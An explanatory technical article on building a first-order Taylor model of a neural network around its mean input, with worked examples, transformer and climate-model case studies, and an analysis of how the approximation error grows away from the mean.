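# Linearising a neural network around the mean of its training data, and when the linear model misleads

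## What it means to linearise a network around its mean input

Linearising a neural network means replacing it, near a chosen input called the expansion point, with the linear function that has the same value and slopes there. The mean of the training data is the usual choice for a typical input. The result is a linear model like those in elementary statistics, with one weight per input feature and a constant. Its main appeal is that people already know how to read a list of coefficients, whereas nobody can directly read the millions of weights a trained network may have.

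### The network as a function

A trained network with fixed weights is a function f that takes a vector x of d numbers and returns a vector of k numbers. In an image classifier, the d inputs are pixel values and the k outputs are class scores.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, work mainly with a small case, the two-layer network with a single output:

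f(x) = α Σᵢ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)

Each hidden unit i multiplies the inputs by its own weights wᵢ, adds up the products and applies a fixed activation function σ to the sum. The network then multiplies each unit's output by a weight aᵢ and adds up the results, and α is a scaling constant. Only σ is nonlinear. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Its slope is 1 when the sum is positive (the unit is on) and 0 when the sum is negative (the unit is off).

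Deeper networks stack many such layers, and the vector of activations passed from one layer to the next is called a hidden state. Many networks, especially transformers, also apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a hidden state's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the mean and variance as computed across the features of a single example. Because the divisor depends on the hidden state itself, this step is not linear either, and doubling every entry barely changes the output.

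A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. Anyone linearising a classifier has to choose between linearising the logits and linearising the probabilities. Logits can take any real value, as a linear function can, whereas probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. The drawback of using logits, as Mucsányi and colleagues note in discussing a related method, is that their coefficients are further removed from the model's final decision than coefficients for probabilities would be.

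### Value plus slope times distance

The mean of the n training inputs is μ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ, computed separately for each coordinate. If the inputs are photographs of equal size, μ is the average photograph. An analyst can also average over a subset, such as the images of one class.

To get the slope of an output with respect to input j, nudge that input by a small amount h, divide the change in the output by h, and let h shrink to zero. The gradient of one output is the list of its d slopes. The Jacobian J(μ) stacks the gradients of all k outputs, so it has k rows and d columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the slope of output i with respect to input j, measured at μ. The first-order Taylor expansion puts these pieces together:

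f(x) ≈ f(μ) + J(μ)(x − μ)

Here f(μ) is the network's actual output at the mean input, x − μ is the displacement of some other input from the mean, and J(μ)(x − μ) converts that displacement into a predicted change in the outputs. The right-hand side is the tangent model. Multiplying out the bracket gives

f(x) ≈ J(μ)x + [f(μ) − J(μ)μ]

which is an affine function: a matrix of weights J(μ) times the input, plus the fixed intercept f(μ) − J(μ)μ. (Strictly, "linear" means no intercept, but hardly anyone keeps to that.) The intercept is the tangent model's output for an input of all zeros, and it need not equal the network's own output there. In much of computer vision the two do coincide, for a dull reason. Mucsányi and colleagues describe subtracting the training mean from every image as standard practice. In those shifted coordinates μ is the zero vector, and the intercept is simply f(0).

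A network small enough to work by hand shows the arithmetic. Take two inputs and two ReLU units:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) − 2·max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

Suppose the mean input μ is (2, 1). Both units are on at this input, with sums of 2 and 1, so f(μ) = 6 − 2 = 4. The slopes are 3 − 2 = 1 for x₁ and 3 + 2 = 5 for x₂. The intercept is 4 − (1·2 + 5·1) = −3, so the tangent model is x₁ + 5x₂ − 3. At (2.5, 1) the network and the tangent model both give 4.5. At (1, 2) the network gives 6 and the tangent model gives 8, because the second unit is off at that input but the tangent model still includes its slope.

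A result in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) explains the exact agreement at (2.5, 1). If a network's only nonlinear parts are ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of a group of values), its expansion has no error in some small neighbourhood of the expansion point. Smooth networks have no such neighbourhood. *HOPE* (2023), which builds higher-order Taylor polynomials of trained networks, gives a looser condition for them, that the high-order terms are safe to drop if the high-order derivatives are much smaller than the low-order ones. In both cases the error tends to grow with distance from μ.

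### Reading the coefficients

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call regression coefficients the ideal form of an interpretable feature effect. If a feature in a linear regression goes up by one unit, the prediction changes by that feature's coefficient, whatever the values of the other features. Each entry of J(μ) is likewise the amount by which one output of the tangent model changes per unit increase in one input, at any starting point. It describes the network itself only close to μ.

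Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought the idea of treating a network as locally linear into image recognition in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to the class score. A deep network has no such weights, so they took the first-order expansion of the class score at a given image and used the gradient instead. They used the logit as the class score, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Plotting the size of the gradient at each pixel gives a saliency map. Each map took one backward pass through the network and needed no labels beyond the image categories, yet the maps contained information about where objects were. A localisation system built on them had a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which trained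 on object locations.

Simonyan and his co-authors expanded the network around the image they wanted to explain, so every image got its own linear model. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, also expanded around that image, but described the purpose of the expansion as prediction. They define a local explanation as a rule that predicts a network's response near a point x₀. For a smooth network, the natural rule is f(x₀) + ⟨∇f(x₀), x − x₀⟩, where ∇f(x₀) is the gradient. This definition is useful because one can measure how often the rule's predictions are wrong.

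They also found a flaw in reading the gradient as saliency. If the classifier is exactly linear, with weights w, the gradient is w for every image, so a map of it cannot show what mattered in any particular one. Their first fix was to ask what happens when pixels fade out, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value.

The objection applies fully to a tangent model at the mean, since J(μ) is the same matrix for all inputs and its coefficients describe sensitivity. The contribution of input j to output i for a particular x is the coefficient times the displacement, Jᵢⱼ(μ)(xⱼ − μⱼ). A pixel at its mean value therefore contributes nothing, however large its coefficient. For each output, the contributions add up to the difference between the tangent model's prediction and the network's output at μ.

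### What choosing the mean assumes

Taylor's formula works at any point where the function is smooth, so the analyst can choose the expansion point. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) looks for a "root point", an input at which the class score is zero, so that the terms of the expansion account for the entire score. The mean is another choice. It is easy to compute, it weights every example equally, and the displacements from it average to zero over the data.

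Statisticians have long known this choice as the "marginal effect at the means". Williams (2011), in *Using Stata's Margins Command to Estimate and Interpret Adjusted Predictions*, grants that such effects are easy to explain and widely used, partly because an older command in the Stata statistics package offered nothing else. But he objects to using the average person as the reference point. In the American health survey he uses, the average adult is 47.57 years old, 10.5 percent black and 52.5 percent female. A real person could have that age but not those percentages, because the data treat race and sex as categories. Scholbeck and colleagues conclude more generally that averaging makes sense only for continuous features. The same problem arises with text, where the average of two word identifiers is not a word, so anyone linearising a language model has to average vectors further inside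 the network.

The mean input can also be impossible when features are continuous, because features can depend on one another. Williams (2012), in *Using the margins command to estimate and interpret adjusted predictions*, fits a model of diabetes that includes both age and age squared. The mean age in the survey is 47.57, and the square of that is about 2,263, but the mean of age squared is 2,559. The difference is the variance of age, which is zero only if everyone is the same age, so the vector of means describes an impossible person. An older command that held age squared at its mean predicted a 37.3% risk for a 70-year-old, when the correct figure from the same model was 10.3%. Neighbouring pixels also constrain each other, though no one has written down the constraints, and the average of many sharp photographs is a blur that no camera would produce.

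The mean input is not necessarily neutral. For a varied set of photographs, it is close to a uniform grey, which can seem to carry no information, but Mucsányi and colleagues warn that grey is evidence for a network whose task is to detect grey boxes. A network's output at the mean is its response to a single unusual image, and may differ a good deal from its average response to real photographs.

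Linearising around μ also assumes that the network behaves sensibly there. Scholbeck and colleagues note that predictive models typically become unreliable where training observations are sparse. If the data form two well-separated clusters of similar size, the mean falls in the empty space between them, and the slopes there may have little to do with the slopes inside either cluster. The mean can still serve as an expansion point, but it is worth checking whether it is typical of the data. Some other linear models rely less on a single artificial input.

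### Inputs, hidden states and weights

A large theoretical literature also speaks of "linearised neural networks" and means something else by it. A network's output depends on its weights θ as well as on its input, so one can write it as f(x; θ), hold x fixed and expand in θ. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the formula, with θ₀ for the weights at the start of training:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇_θ f(x; θ₀)⟩

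The gradient here is taken with respect to the weights. Theorists use this expansion because under some conditions the weights hardly move during training, and training the network then becomes a linear regression problem, which they know how to analyse. The neural tangent kernel, which is part of this line of work, compares two inputs by taking the inner product of the network's weight gradients at those inputs.

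The model f_lin is linear in the change in weights but generally not in x. For the two-layer network above, f_lin is a weighted sum of the terms σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) and σ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)x, where wᵢ are the starting weights and σ′ is the derivative of σ. With ordinary activation functions, these terms are nonlinear in x, so f_lin has no single coefficient for each pixel.

Software can hide the difference between linearising a network in its weights and linearising it in its input. The function *neural_tangents.linearize*, from the Neural Tangents library, takes a network and a set of parameters and returns the first-order expansion around those parameters. Someone who wanted the tangent model at the mean input would get the wrong model, with no error message. Experimental results for one kind of linearisation don't carry over to the other either. *Taylorized Training* (2020) compared ordinary training of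 a four-layer image network with training of its expansion in the weights. The linearised version had difficulty training past the initial phase, while higher-order versions followed the real network much more closely. This is evidence about how a network changes as its weights move during training, but it doesn't show how sharply the trained network's output curves as its input changes.

We can also expand the network in a hidden state instead of the input. If we split the network into early layers g and later layers h, so that f(x) = h(g(x)), we can treat the hidden state z = g(x) as the input to h. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data, expands h around each example's own hidden state. It alters the state slightly and estimates the new outputs as the old outputs plus the gradient times the alteration. To use a typical hidden state instead,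 an analyst can average z over the data and expand h around that average. The average is in general not g(μ), the hidden state that the mean input produces, because g is also nonlinear. Anyone who linearises the later layers therefore has to state which of these two points they used.

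## Building the linear model step by step

Computing a tangent model takes a few lines of code. The harder part comes earlier, when the analyst decides which inputs to average, which output to follow and where in the network to expand, because these decisions fix what the coefficients mean. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Choose the inputs to explain, and average them in the form in which the network receives them.
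2. Choose the output: a logit, a difference between two logits, or a probability.
3. Choose the level at which to expand: the raw input or a hidden state.
4. Compute f(μ) and J(μ).
5. Form the intercept, f(μ) − J(μ)μ.
6. Multiply each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation before ranking the features.

A small smooth network will serve as an example:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂)

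The network has two hidden units. Its activation function, tanh, is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 with slope 1 − tanh²(z) at z. Suppose the mean input is (0.5, 0).

### The inputs and their mean

The expansion point should be the mean of the inputs whose outputs need explaining, which may be a small part of the training data. *Understanding of Non-linear Parametric Regression and Classification Models* (Bocklitz, 2019) applies almost exactly this procedure to a network that distinguishes two species of iris. The standard dataset has three species, but Bocklitz removed the third before training and averaged the remaining 100 flowers. Their mean has a sepal length of 6.262 cm, a sepal width of 2.872 cm, a petal length of 4.906 cm and a petal width of 1.676 cm. Including the third species in the average would have moved the expansion point away from the region where the network has to distinguish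 the other two.

Averaging should come after preprocessing. The order makes no difference if the preprocessing only shifts, rescales or takes weighted sums of the features, but it matters for a logarithm. For example, the mean of 1 and 100 is 50.5, whose base-10 logarithm is 1.70, but the mean of their logarithms is 1. A network that receives these logarithms as inputs should therefore be linearised around 1.

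The analyst can still report slopes in the original units. Bocklitz's second network uses Raman spectra, which record how strongly a sample scatters light at each of many wavenumbers, to highlight cell nuclei. Preprocessing compresses each spectrum into 60 weighted sums called principal components, whose slopes would mean little to a chemist. Bocklitz therefore also differentiated through the compression to get one slope per wavenumber, and plotted these slopes under the mean spectrum. The slope is positive at 785 cm⁻¹, where DNA and RNA vibrate, as expected for a detector of nuclei.

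Categorical features may call for a different reference point. *Interpretable Neural Networks based classifiers for categorical inputs* (2021) expands the network at a vector of all zeros, which it acknowledges is an invalid input. As with the mean, the aim is to describe how the network treats all possible inputs rather than one in particular. The paper also gives a second way to find the coefficients, by changing the artificial input and recording how the output responds. This may be more useful for a feature that is either present or absent, since such a feature never changes by a tiny amount in real inputs.

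### The output

With two classes, choosing between logit and probability changes the size of the coefficients but not the ranking of the features. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns a single logit s into a probability p, and its slope is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit, so every coefficient shrinks by the same factor. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a confident network can have large logit coefficients and probability coefficients near zero.

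With more classes the order can change too. The gradient of class i's probability is

∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇sⱼ)

and so depends on what a feature does to every class's logit. A single logit has the opposite weakness. A feature that raises all the logits equally has a positive coefficient for every class, yet it changes no probability at all. The difference between two logits avoids this problem, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It suits questions of the form "why this class and not that one?"

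The main reason to expand the probability rather than the logit is that the probability may be the number people use. Klute, Monsch and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification*, study networks that separate a rare particle signal from background events, as physicists do at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They expand the sigmoid output, and read a large coefficient as a sign that the output is changing from background to signal in that region. But they average the sizes of the slopes over many events. A tangent model at the mean uses the slopes at only one point, and if the probability there is close to 0 or 1, the sigmoid is nearly flat and can make those slopes misleadingly small. The logit is therefore the safer default for such a model.

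### The level

Raw inputs are the natural choice when each has a meaning of its own. The particle physicists have at most a few tens of inputs, such as masses, momenta and angles. A physicist can judge whether the slope for a mass is plausible, but the slope for a single pixel is much harder to interpret in isolation.

Expanding in a hidden state rather than the raw input leaves fewer nonlinear layers between the expansion point and the output, so the linear model will often hold over a wider range. Hidden states can also be averaged when the raw inputs cannot, as with text. However, a hidden state's entries usually have no names, so someone has to find out what a direction in the hidden state represents before they can interpret its coefficient.

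### Computing the value and the slopes

Running the network once at μ gives f(μ). In the example, both hidden units receive a sum of 0.5, and tanh(0.5) is 0.46212, so f(μ) = 2·0.46212 + 0.46212 = 1.386.

The chain rule gives the slopes. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, a preprint that treats neural networks with the tools of control engineering, sets out the calculation layer by layer. Let Wₗ be the weight matrix of layer l and Dₗ a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of that layer's activation functions at the expansion point. For a network with L layers,

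J(μ) = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂W₂ D₁W₁

The weights are the same for every input, so moving the expansion point changes the Jacobian only through the D matrices. In the example, both activation slopes are 1 − 0.46212² = 0.7864. The output weights are 2 and 1. x₁ enters both units with a plus sign, while x₂ enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. The slope for x₁ is therefore 2·0.7864 + 0.7864 = 2.359, and the slope for x₂ is 2·0.7864 − 0.7864 = 0.786.

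Partial products of the same matrices give the slopes of the hidden units with respect to the input. Moon works through a network with one input and two hidden layers of two units each, at the input 0.5. The slopes are 0.740 and −0.238 in the first layer, and 0.464 and 0.073 in the second. Although the weights leading into the last unit, 0.5 and 0.9, are not small, it barely responds to the input at this point because the two signals that reach it largely cancel.

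Nobody multiplies these matrices by hand for a real network. Automatic differentiation, which libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow provide, applies the chain rule to the program that computes the network, and its slopes are exact up to rounding. It can work through the product from either end. Reverse mode, the method used in training, starts from the output and needs one backward pass for each output. Forward mode starts from the input and needs one pass for each input. The alternative is finite differences, which means nudging one input at a time and running the network again. The number of passes, with d inputs and k outputs, is as follows:

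| Method | Passes for value and Jacobian | One logit, colour image of 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse mode | 1 forward, k backward | 2 |
| Forward mode | about d | 150,528 |
| Finite differences, one-sided | d + 1 forward | 150,529 |
| Finite differences, two-sided | 2d + 1 forward | 301,057 |

A backward pass takes somewhat more computation than a forward one, but for a network with many inputs and one output of interest, a single backward pass takes far less than a separate forward pass for each input. *HOPE* also uses forward and backward passes to compute higher derivatives at a reference input. Klute and colleagues wrote a PyTorch package, TaylorAnalysis, for first- and higher-order derivatives.

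Finite differences remain useful when the network is small or when the analyst can only query it. Bocklitz chose them because they include every scaling and compression step automatically, while someone who works from the formulas can forget one. The step must be neither too large nor too small. In the example, raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a slope of 2.248, about 5 percent too low, because the curve flattens over that interval. Comparing 0.4 with 0.6 gives 2.357, which is nearly right. In 32-bit arithmetic, a step of one millionth changes the output so little that rounding alone can shift the slope by about 5 percent.

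Before linearising, the analyst has to put the network in evaluation mode, because networks often contain parts that behave differently in training, such as dropout, which switches off units at random. ReLUs can also cause a problem, because their slope is undefined when their sum is exactly zero, and libraries usually return 0 there without a warning. If the training data have a mean of zero and the first layer of a ReLU network has no constant terms, every unit in that layer has a sum of exactly zero when the input is μ, and the software returns a Jacobian of zeros.

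### The intercept, and reading the result

The example's intercept is 1.386 − (2.359·0.5 + 0.786·0) = 0.207, so the complete linear model is

f(x₁, x₂) ≈ 0.207 + 2.359x₁ + 0.786x₂

Raising x₁ by 0.1 from the mean should raise the output by about 0.236, and raising x₂ by 0.1 should raise it by about 0.079. With both changes, the linear model predicts 1.701 at (0.6, 0.1), where the network's output is 1.671. The gap widens further from the mean because tanh levels off while the linear model keeps the same slope. At (0, 0), the linear model gives 0.207 and the network gives 0.

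The coefficient of x₁ is three times that of x₂, although both hidden units respond equally strongly to the two inputs. The coefficient of x₂ is smaller because the hidden units' contributions to it, 1.573 and −0.786, partly cancel. At another expansion point, where the two activation slopes differ, the balance between these contributions would be different.

Ranking also depends on how much each feature varies. If x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.05 and x₂ one of 0.2, a typical change in x₁ changes the linear model's output by 2.359·0.05 = 0.118, and a typical change in x₂ changes it by 0.157, so x₂ now ranks first. Without multiplying by the standard deviation, the order depends on the units of measurement, since recording a length in millimetres instead of centimetres divides its coefficient by ten.

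The iris network shows the same reversal. Its output at the mean flower is 0.46, on a scale where 0 stands for the species versicolor and 1 for virginica. Bocklitz reports these slopes per centimetre: −1.82 for sepal length, −3.12 for sepal width, 5.17 for petal length and 6.29 for petal width. Longer or wider petals therefore raise the output towards virginica, and larger sepals lower it. Petal width has the largest slope, but petal length varies about twice as much among these flowers, with a standard deviation of 0.826 cm against 0.425 cm. Multiplying each slope by its standard deviation puts petal length ahead, at 4.27 against 2.67 for petal width.

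Using the scaled numbers, the linear model predicts an output of 4.73 for a flower whose petals are one standard deviation longer than average, although the network was trained to output 0 or 1. The linear model almost certainly becomes inaccurate well within that distance of the mean. Bocklitz included the second-order terms when making predictions, and the approximation still misclassified five of the 100 flowers, compared with one for the network.

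Many networks receive features that are already in units of standard deviations. In *Identifying the relevant dependencies of the neural network response*, Wunsch, Friese and colleagues (2018) subtracted each input's mean and divided by its standard deviation before ranking 30 measurements from simulated particle collisions. Slopes with respect to such inputs already include the original standard deviation, so multiplying by it would count it twice.

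### What changes in a transformer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a transformer keeps a hidden state for each token position. Sentences can't be averaged, so the analyst averages these hidden states instead. Two kinds of sublayer alternate in updating the hidden states: attention sublayers, which bring in information from other positions, and MLP sublayers (small ordinary networks called multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately.

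To build a tangent model, the analyst picks a layer and a position, such as the last token, runs the model on many texts and averages the hidden states at that layer and position. The analyst then takes one text as context, replaces its hidden state at the chosen position with the average, leaves the hidden states at the other positions unchanged, and runs the remaining layers to get the value and the slopes. The value and slopes depend on the chosen text, because later attention sublayers read from the other positions. It therefore makes sense to repeat the calculation with several texts and see how much the coefficients change. Expanding a single MLP sublayer avoids this problem, since its output at each position depends only on its input at that position.

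An attention head computes a weight for every position it can read from, then uses those weights to sum linearly transformed hidden states. The head isn't linear, because the weights also depend on the hidden states. An analyst can make it exactly linear by freezing the weights, which means treating their values from one run as constants. The slopes then describe what the head carries from the positions it attended to in that run. If the analyst instead differentiates through the weights, the slopes also capture how a change in the hidden states would shift the head's attention, and only this version gives the true derivative of the model.

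Normalisation involves a similar choice between using the true slope and freezing the divisor. Consider a simplified version that divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8). Rescaling the vector doesn't change the output, so the true slope in the vector's own direction is zero. If we freeze the divisor at 5, the linear model wrongly predicts (1.2, 1.6) for (6, 8). Freezing can still be the better choice for tracing where a result came from. With the true slopes, the contributions of all the parts that make up the vector add up to zero, which correctly describes the effect of rescaling but is useless for dividing credit among the parts.

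### Tracing features through MLP sublayers

Interpretability researchers faced these choices in 2024, when they used linearisation to work out how small transformers compute particular features. The features came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary, here with 16,384 entries. Many of these directions represent something recognisable, but each typically depends on many MLP neurons at once, so you can't read what activates it directly from the weights.

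The researchers picked an example where a feature was strongly active and took the gradient of the feature's score with respect to the input of the MLP sublayer. This gave them a direction in the hidden state. They then compared that direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, about 48,000 in total, to get a list of tokens that should activate the feature.

One feature seemed to respond to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code. That token ranked first, but a Hindi character also ranked high. Running the model on that character confirmed that the feature responds to it, though more weakly. The usual method of looking at the examples with the highest activation had not revealed this.

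The linear model was also misleading for a feature that responds to the ending of words like "doesn't". Attention contributed very little in the linear model, but replacing the attention output with one from an unrelated text changed the feature's activation substantially.

The gradients also varied with the expansion point. For a feature in the two-layer model, the researchers compared gradients from 48 examples using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.70 among the 24 examples with the highest activation, but only 0.11 between those examples and the other 24. A single linear model might reasonably approximate the MLP on examples where this feature is active, but a mean over all text would mix two groups in which the MLP behaves quite differently.

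They advised freezing the normalisation, partly because gradients taken at different words then agreed better. But better agreement doesn't guarantee accurate attributions. When they compared the linear attributions with the effect of deleting each component, freezing had helped for some features and ruined the attributions for another. The project was a two-week exploration of five features in models with one or two layers, so its results are weak evidence about large models.

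### Linearised convection in climate models

A better-tested use comes from climate science. Global climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes too wide to represent individual storm clouds, so they need a separate rule for the heating and moistening that clouds cause. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a network to supply this rule, using data from a simulation with a 4 km grid. For each 160 km wide column of air, the network takes the temperature and humidity at every height and predicts the heating and moistening at every height. When they connected the network to a climate model, the simulation crashed within days.

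To find out why, they used automatic differentiation to compute the network's Jacobian at the mean equatorial sounding, the average vertical profile of the air at the equator. They compared it with the responses Kuang had obtained by disturbing a detailed cloud simulation. In Kuang's results, heating at a given height depends mainly on the air below, as it should when clouds grow upwards. The network's predictions instead depended heavily on humidity near 200 millibars, around the top of the layer where weather happens. With one extra gram of water per kilogram of air there, the network predicted more than 10 grams per kilogram per day of drying at every lower level.

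Brenowitz and Bretherton concluded that the network's predictions reversed cause and effect. Storms carry moisture to the upper atmosphere, so moisture there is a good sign of rain below, but it doesn't cause the rain. In a coupled simulation, this mistake creates a feedback loop: extra moisture aloft increases the predicted heating, the heated air rises, and the rising air brings up more moisture. They retrained the network without humidity from above roughly the 450-millibar level or temperature from above roughly the 225-millibar level. The new version ran for up to 100 days without crashing. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because removing the specific inputs identified with the linear model fixed the fault.

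Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, asked whether the Jacobian could be used to predict a crash. For most of their analysis of this network, they expanded around the tropical mean profile. They combined the Jacobian with linear equations for gravity waves, in which air moves up and down under buoyancy, and calculated which waves would grow and how fast they would travel. With all inputs present, the growing waves travelled at up to 50 metres per second. Some growing waves still travelled at 100 metres per second when the upper-humidity coefficients were set to zero, and at 50 metres per second when the upper-temperature coefficients were set to zero instead. With both sets at zero, the fastest growing wave moved at 1 metre per second, which matched the stability of the retrained network. Growing waves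 that stayed nearly in place did not cause crashes.

They acknowledge that their base state, the tropical mean profile, is not an equilibrium, meaning that the atmosphere would not stay in it if left alone. Some of the growth in the linear model may therefore be ordinary drift towards equilibrium rather than a fault in the network.

They also checked how the network behaves at averaged inputs in general. They sorted the columns by moisture and by the stability of the lower atmosphere, averaged the inputs within each bin and ran the network on each average column. Its predictions of rainfall minus evaporation differed from the true bin averages by around 10 mm per day, which they considered relatively small. This check is easy to run, and every expansion around a mean assumes that the network behaves reasonably at averaged inputs.

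Brenowitz and colleagues had to change the method for a second pair of networks, which other researchers had trained on a different climate model. One was known to run stably for years, and the other always crashed within two weeks. Jacobians at a single base state were so noisy that even the stable network appeared to support growing waves that travelled faster than 300 metres per second. Brenowitz and colleagues took this as a sign that the network's response changed sharply with small changes in its inputs. They made many copies of the base state, multiplied each entry by a slightly different random factor, and averaged the Jacobians over the copies. For the network that crashed, they used the column of air where the crash had started as the base state, instead of the mean.

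With 1 percent noise, the averaged Jacobian of the unstable network had many waves that grew at about 1 per day and travelled at 5 to 20 metres per second, while that of the stable network had only a few slowly growing waves. Raising the noise to 25 percent cut the fastest growth rate for these travelling waves to about 0.001 per day. This suggested that averaging the network's own predictions over noisy inputs would stabilise the climate model, and the group tested it with 128 noisy copies per column. No simulation lasted more than 21 days with noise of 15 percent or less, but longer runs became possible at 20 percent. The linear calculation had placed the change at around 16 percent, even though it left out the Earth's rotation and the crashes began outside the tropics.

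## How the error grows away from the mean

Close to μ, the error of a smooth network's tangent model grows with the square of the distance from μ, so doubling the distance makes the error about four times as large. This rule no longer holds further out. On real data, the size of the error depends mostly on whether the network curves in the directions in which the data vary.

### The second-order remainder

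The remainder is the network's output minus the tangent model's output. To derive it for a single output, write δ = x − μ for the displacement and follow the straight line from μ to x. Let g(t) = f(μ + tδ), so that t = 0 is the mean and t = 1 is x. The slope of g at the start is the gradient times δ, which is the change the tangent model predicts. Everything it misses comes from changes in the slope along the way:

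g″(t) = δᵀH(μ + tδ)δ

H is the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row j and column k measures how fast the slope for input j changes as input k increases. Integrating twice gives the remainder exactly:

f(x) − [f(μ) + J(μ)δ] = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(μ + tδ)δ dt

The factor 1 − t appears because a change of slope at t affects the output only over the rest of the path, which is a fraction 1 − t of its length, so earlier changes have more effect. If H barely changes between μ and x, it can come out of the integral. The integral of 1 − t from 0 to 1 is ½, so the remainder is approximately ½δᵀHδ, with H evaluated at μ.

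A bound follows from the same formula. Let M be the greatest curvature in any direction at any point on the path (the largest absolute eigenvalue of H). Then δᵀHδ is never larger in size than M‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the distance from the mean, and so

|remainder| ≤ ½M‖δ‖²

The tanh network from the previous section shows how well these formulas work. At its mean input, (0.5, 0), the second derivative of both activation functions is −2 · 0.46212 · 0.7864 = −0.727. The diagonal entries of H are three times that, −2.181, and the off-diagonal entries are −0.727. For δ = (0.1, 0.1), the second-order estimate is therefore ½(−2.181 − 2 · 0.727 − 2.181) · 0.01 = −0.029. The true remainder is −0.030. The table continues in the same direction:

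| Input | Network | Tangent model | Remainder | ½δᵀHδ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.1) | 1.671 | 1.701 | −0.030 | −0.029 |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 1.895 | 2.016 | −0.121 | −0.116 |
| (1.0, 0.5) | 2.272 | 2.959 | −0.687 | −0.727 |
| (1.5, 1.0) | 2.435 | 4.532 | −2.097 | −2.907 |
| (2.5, 2.0) | 2.462 | 7.678 | −5.216 | −11.630 |

The input (1.5, 1) is ten times as far from the mean as (0.6, 0.1), but its error is only about seventy times as large. The square rule would give a hundred, but it holds only when H is constant, and here H shrinks as the input moves away from the mean. The sum entering the first hidden unit rises from 0.5 to 2.5, where tanh is almost flat and its second derivative is only −0.05. Beyond that point the network's output hardly changes while the tangent model keeps rising at the same rate, so the error grows roughly in proportion to the distance. Between the last two rows,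 the distance doubles and the error grows about 2.5 times.

The bound holds throughout but becomes looser farther from the mean. The curvature of tanh is greatest when its input is about 0.66, which makes M equal to 3.08 on these paths. At (0.6, 0.1), the bound is 0.031, only slightly above the true error. At (1.5, 1), it is 3.08, about one and a half times the true error.

The relative error is the error divided by the change in the network's output from its value at μ. At (0.6, 0.1) it is 11 percent. At (1.5, 1) it is 200 percent, because the network's output rises by 1.05 and the tangent model predicts a rise of 3.15. Near the mean, the change grows in proportion to the distance and the error grows with the square of the distance, so the relative error grows in proportion to the distance.

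### The average error

The tangent model's average prediction over the data is f(μ), because the displacements average to zero. The network's average output is usually different, and the difference is approximately the average of ½δᵀHδ over the data. The average of δⱼδₖ is by definition the covariance of inputs j and k, so the difference is about ½tr(HΣ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Calculating this means multiplying each entry of H by the matching entry of Σ, adding the products and halving the total.

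The tangent model's average error, measured as prediction minus output, is therefore about −½tr(HΣ). Suppose the two inputs of the tanh network are uncorrelated, with the standard deviations used earlier, 0.05 and 0.2. Then tr(HΣ) = −2.181 · (0.0025 + 0.04) = −0.093. The network's average output is about 1.34, compared with 1.386 at the mean input, so the tangent model is too high by about 0.046 on average. This error is not negligible, because a typical change in x₂ moves the tangent model's output by only 0.157.

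The same formula explains the impossible average person in Williams's diabetes model. The second derivative of x² is 2, so the formula gives the variance of age as the gap. This result is exact because x² has no higher-order terms.

Adding ½tr(HΣ) to the intercept would remove most of the average error, but it would not change the slopes or how much the error varies from one input to the next.

### Why hardly any data lie near the mean

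With one normally distributed input, about two thirds of the data lie within one standard deviation of the mean, but with many inputs almost none do. Each of d independent inputs, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, adds 1 on average to the squared distance from μ, so a typical point lies about √d from the mean. For the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, that distance is about 28.

The distances also vary little. For independent normal inputs, the standard deviation of the distance is about 0.7 however large d is, so nearly every point in the 784-dimensional example is between 26 and 30 units from the mean. Almost no points lie in the small neighbourhood where Taylor's formula is most accurate. Real pixels are correlated, which makes the distances vary more but leaves the average squared distance at 784.

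Putting this distance into the bound gives an error of up to ½ · 784 · M = 392M. The actual error can be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the whole displacement points in the direction of greatest curvature. If the network curves in only one direction, only the part of the displacement along that direction produces any error. That part has a variance of 1, so the average remainder is ½M.

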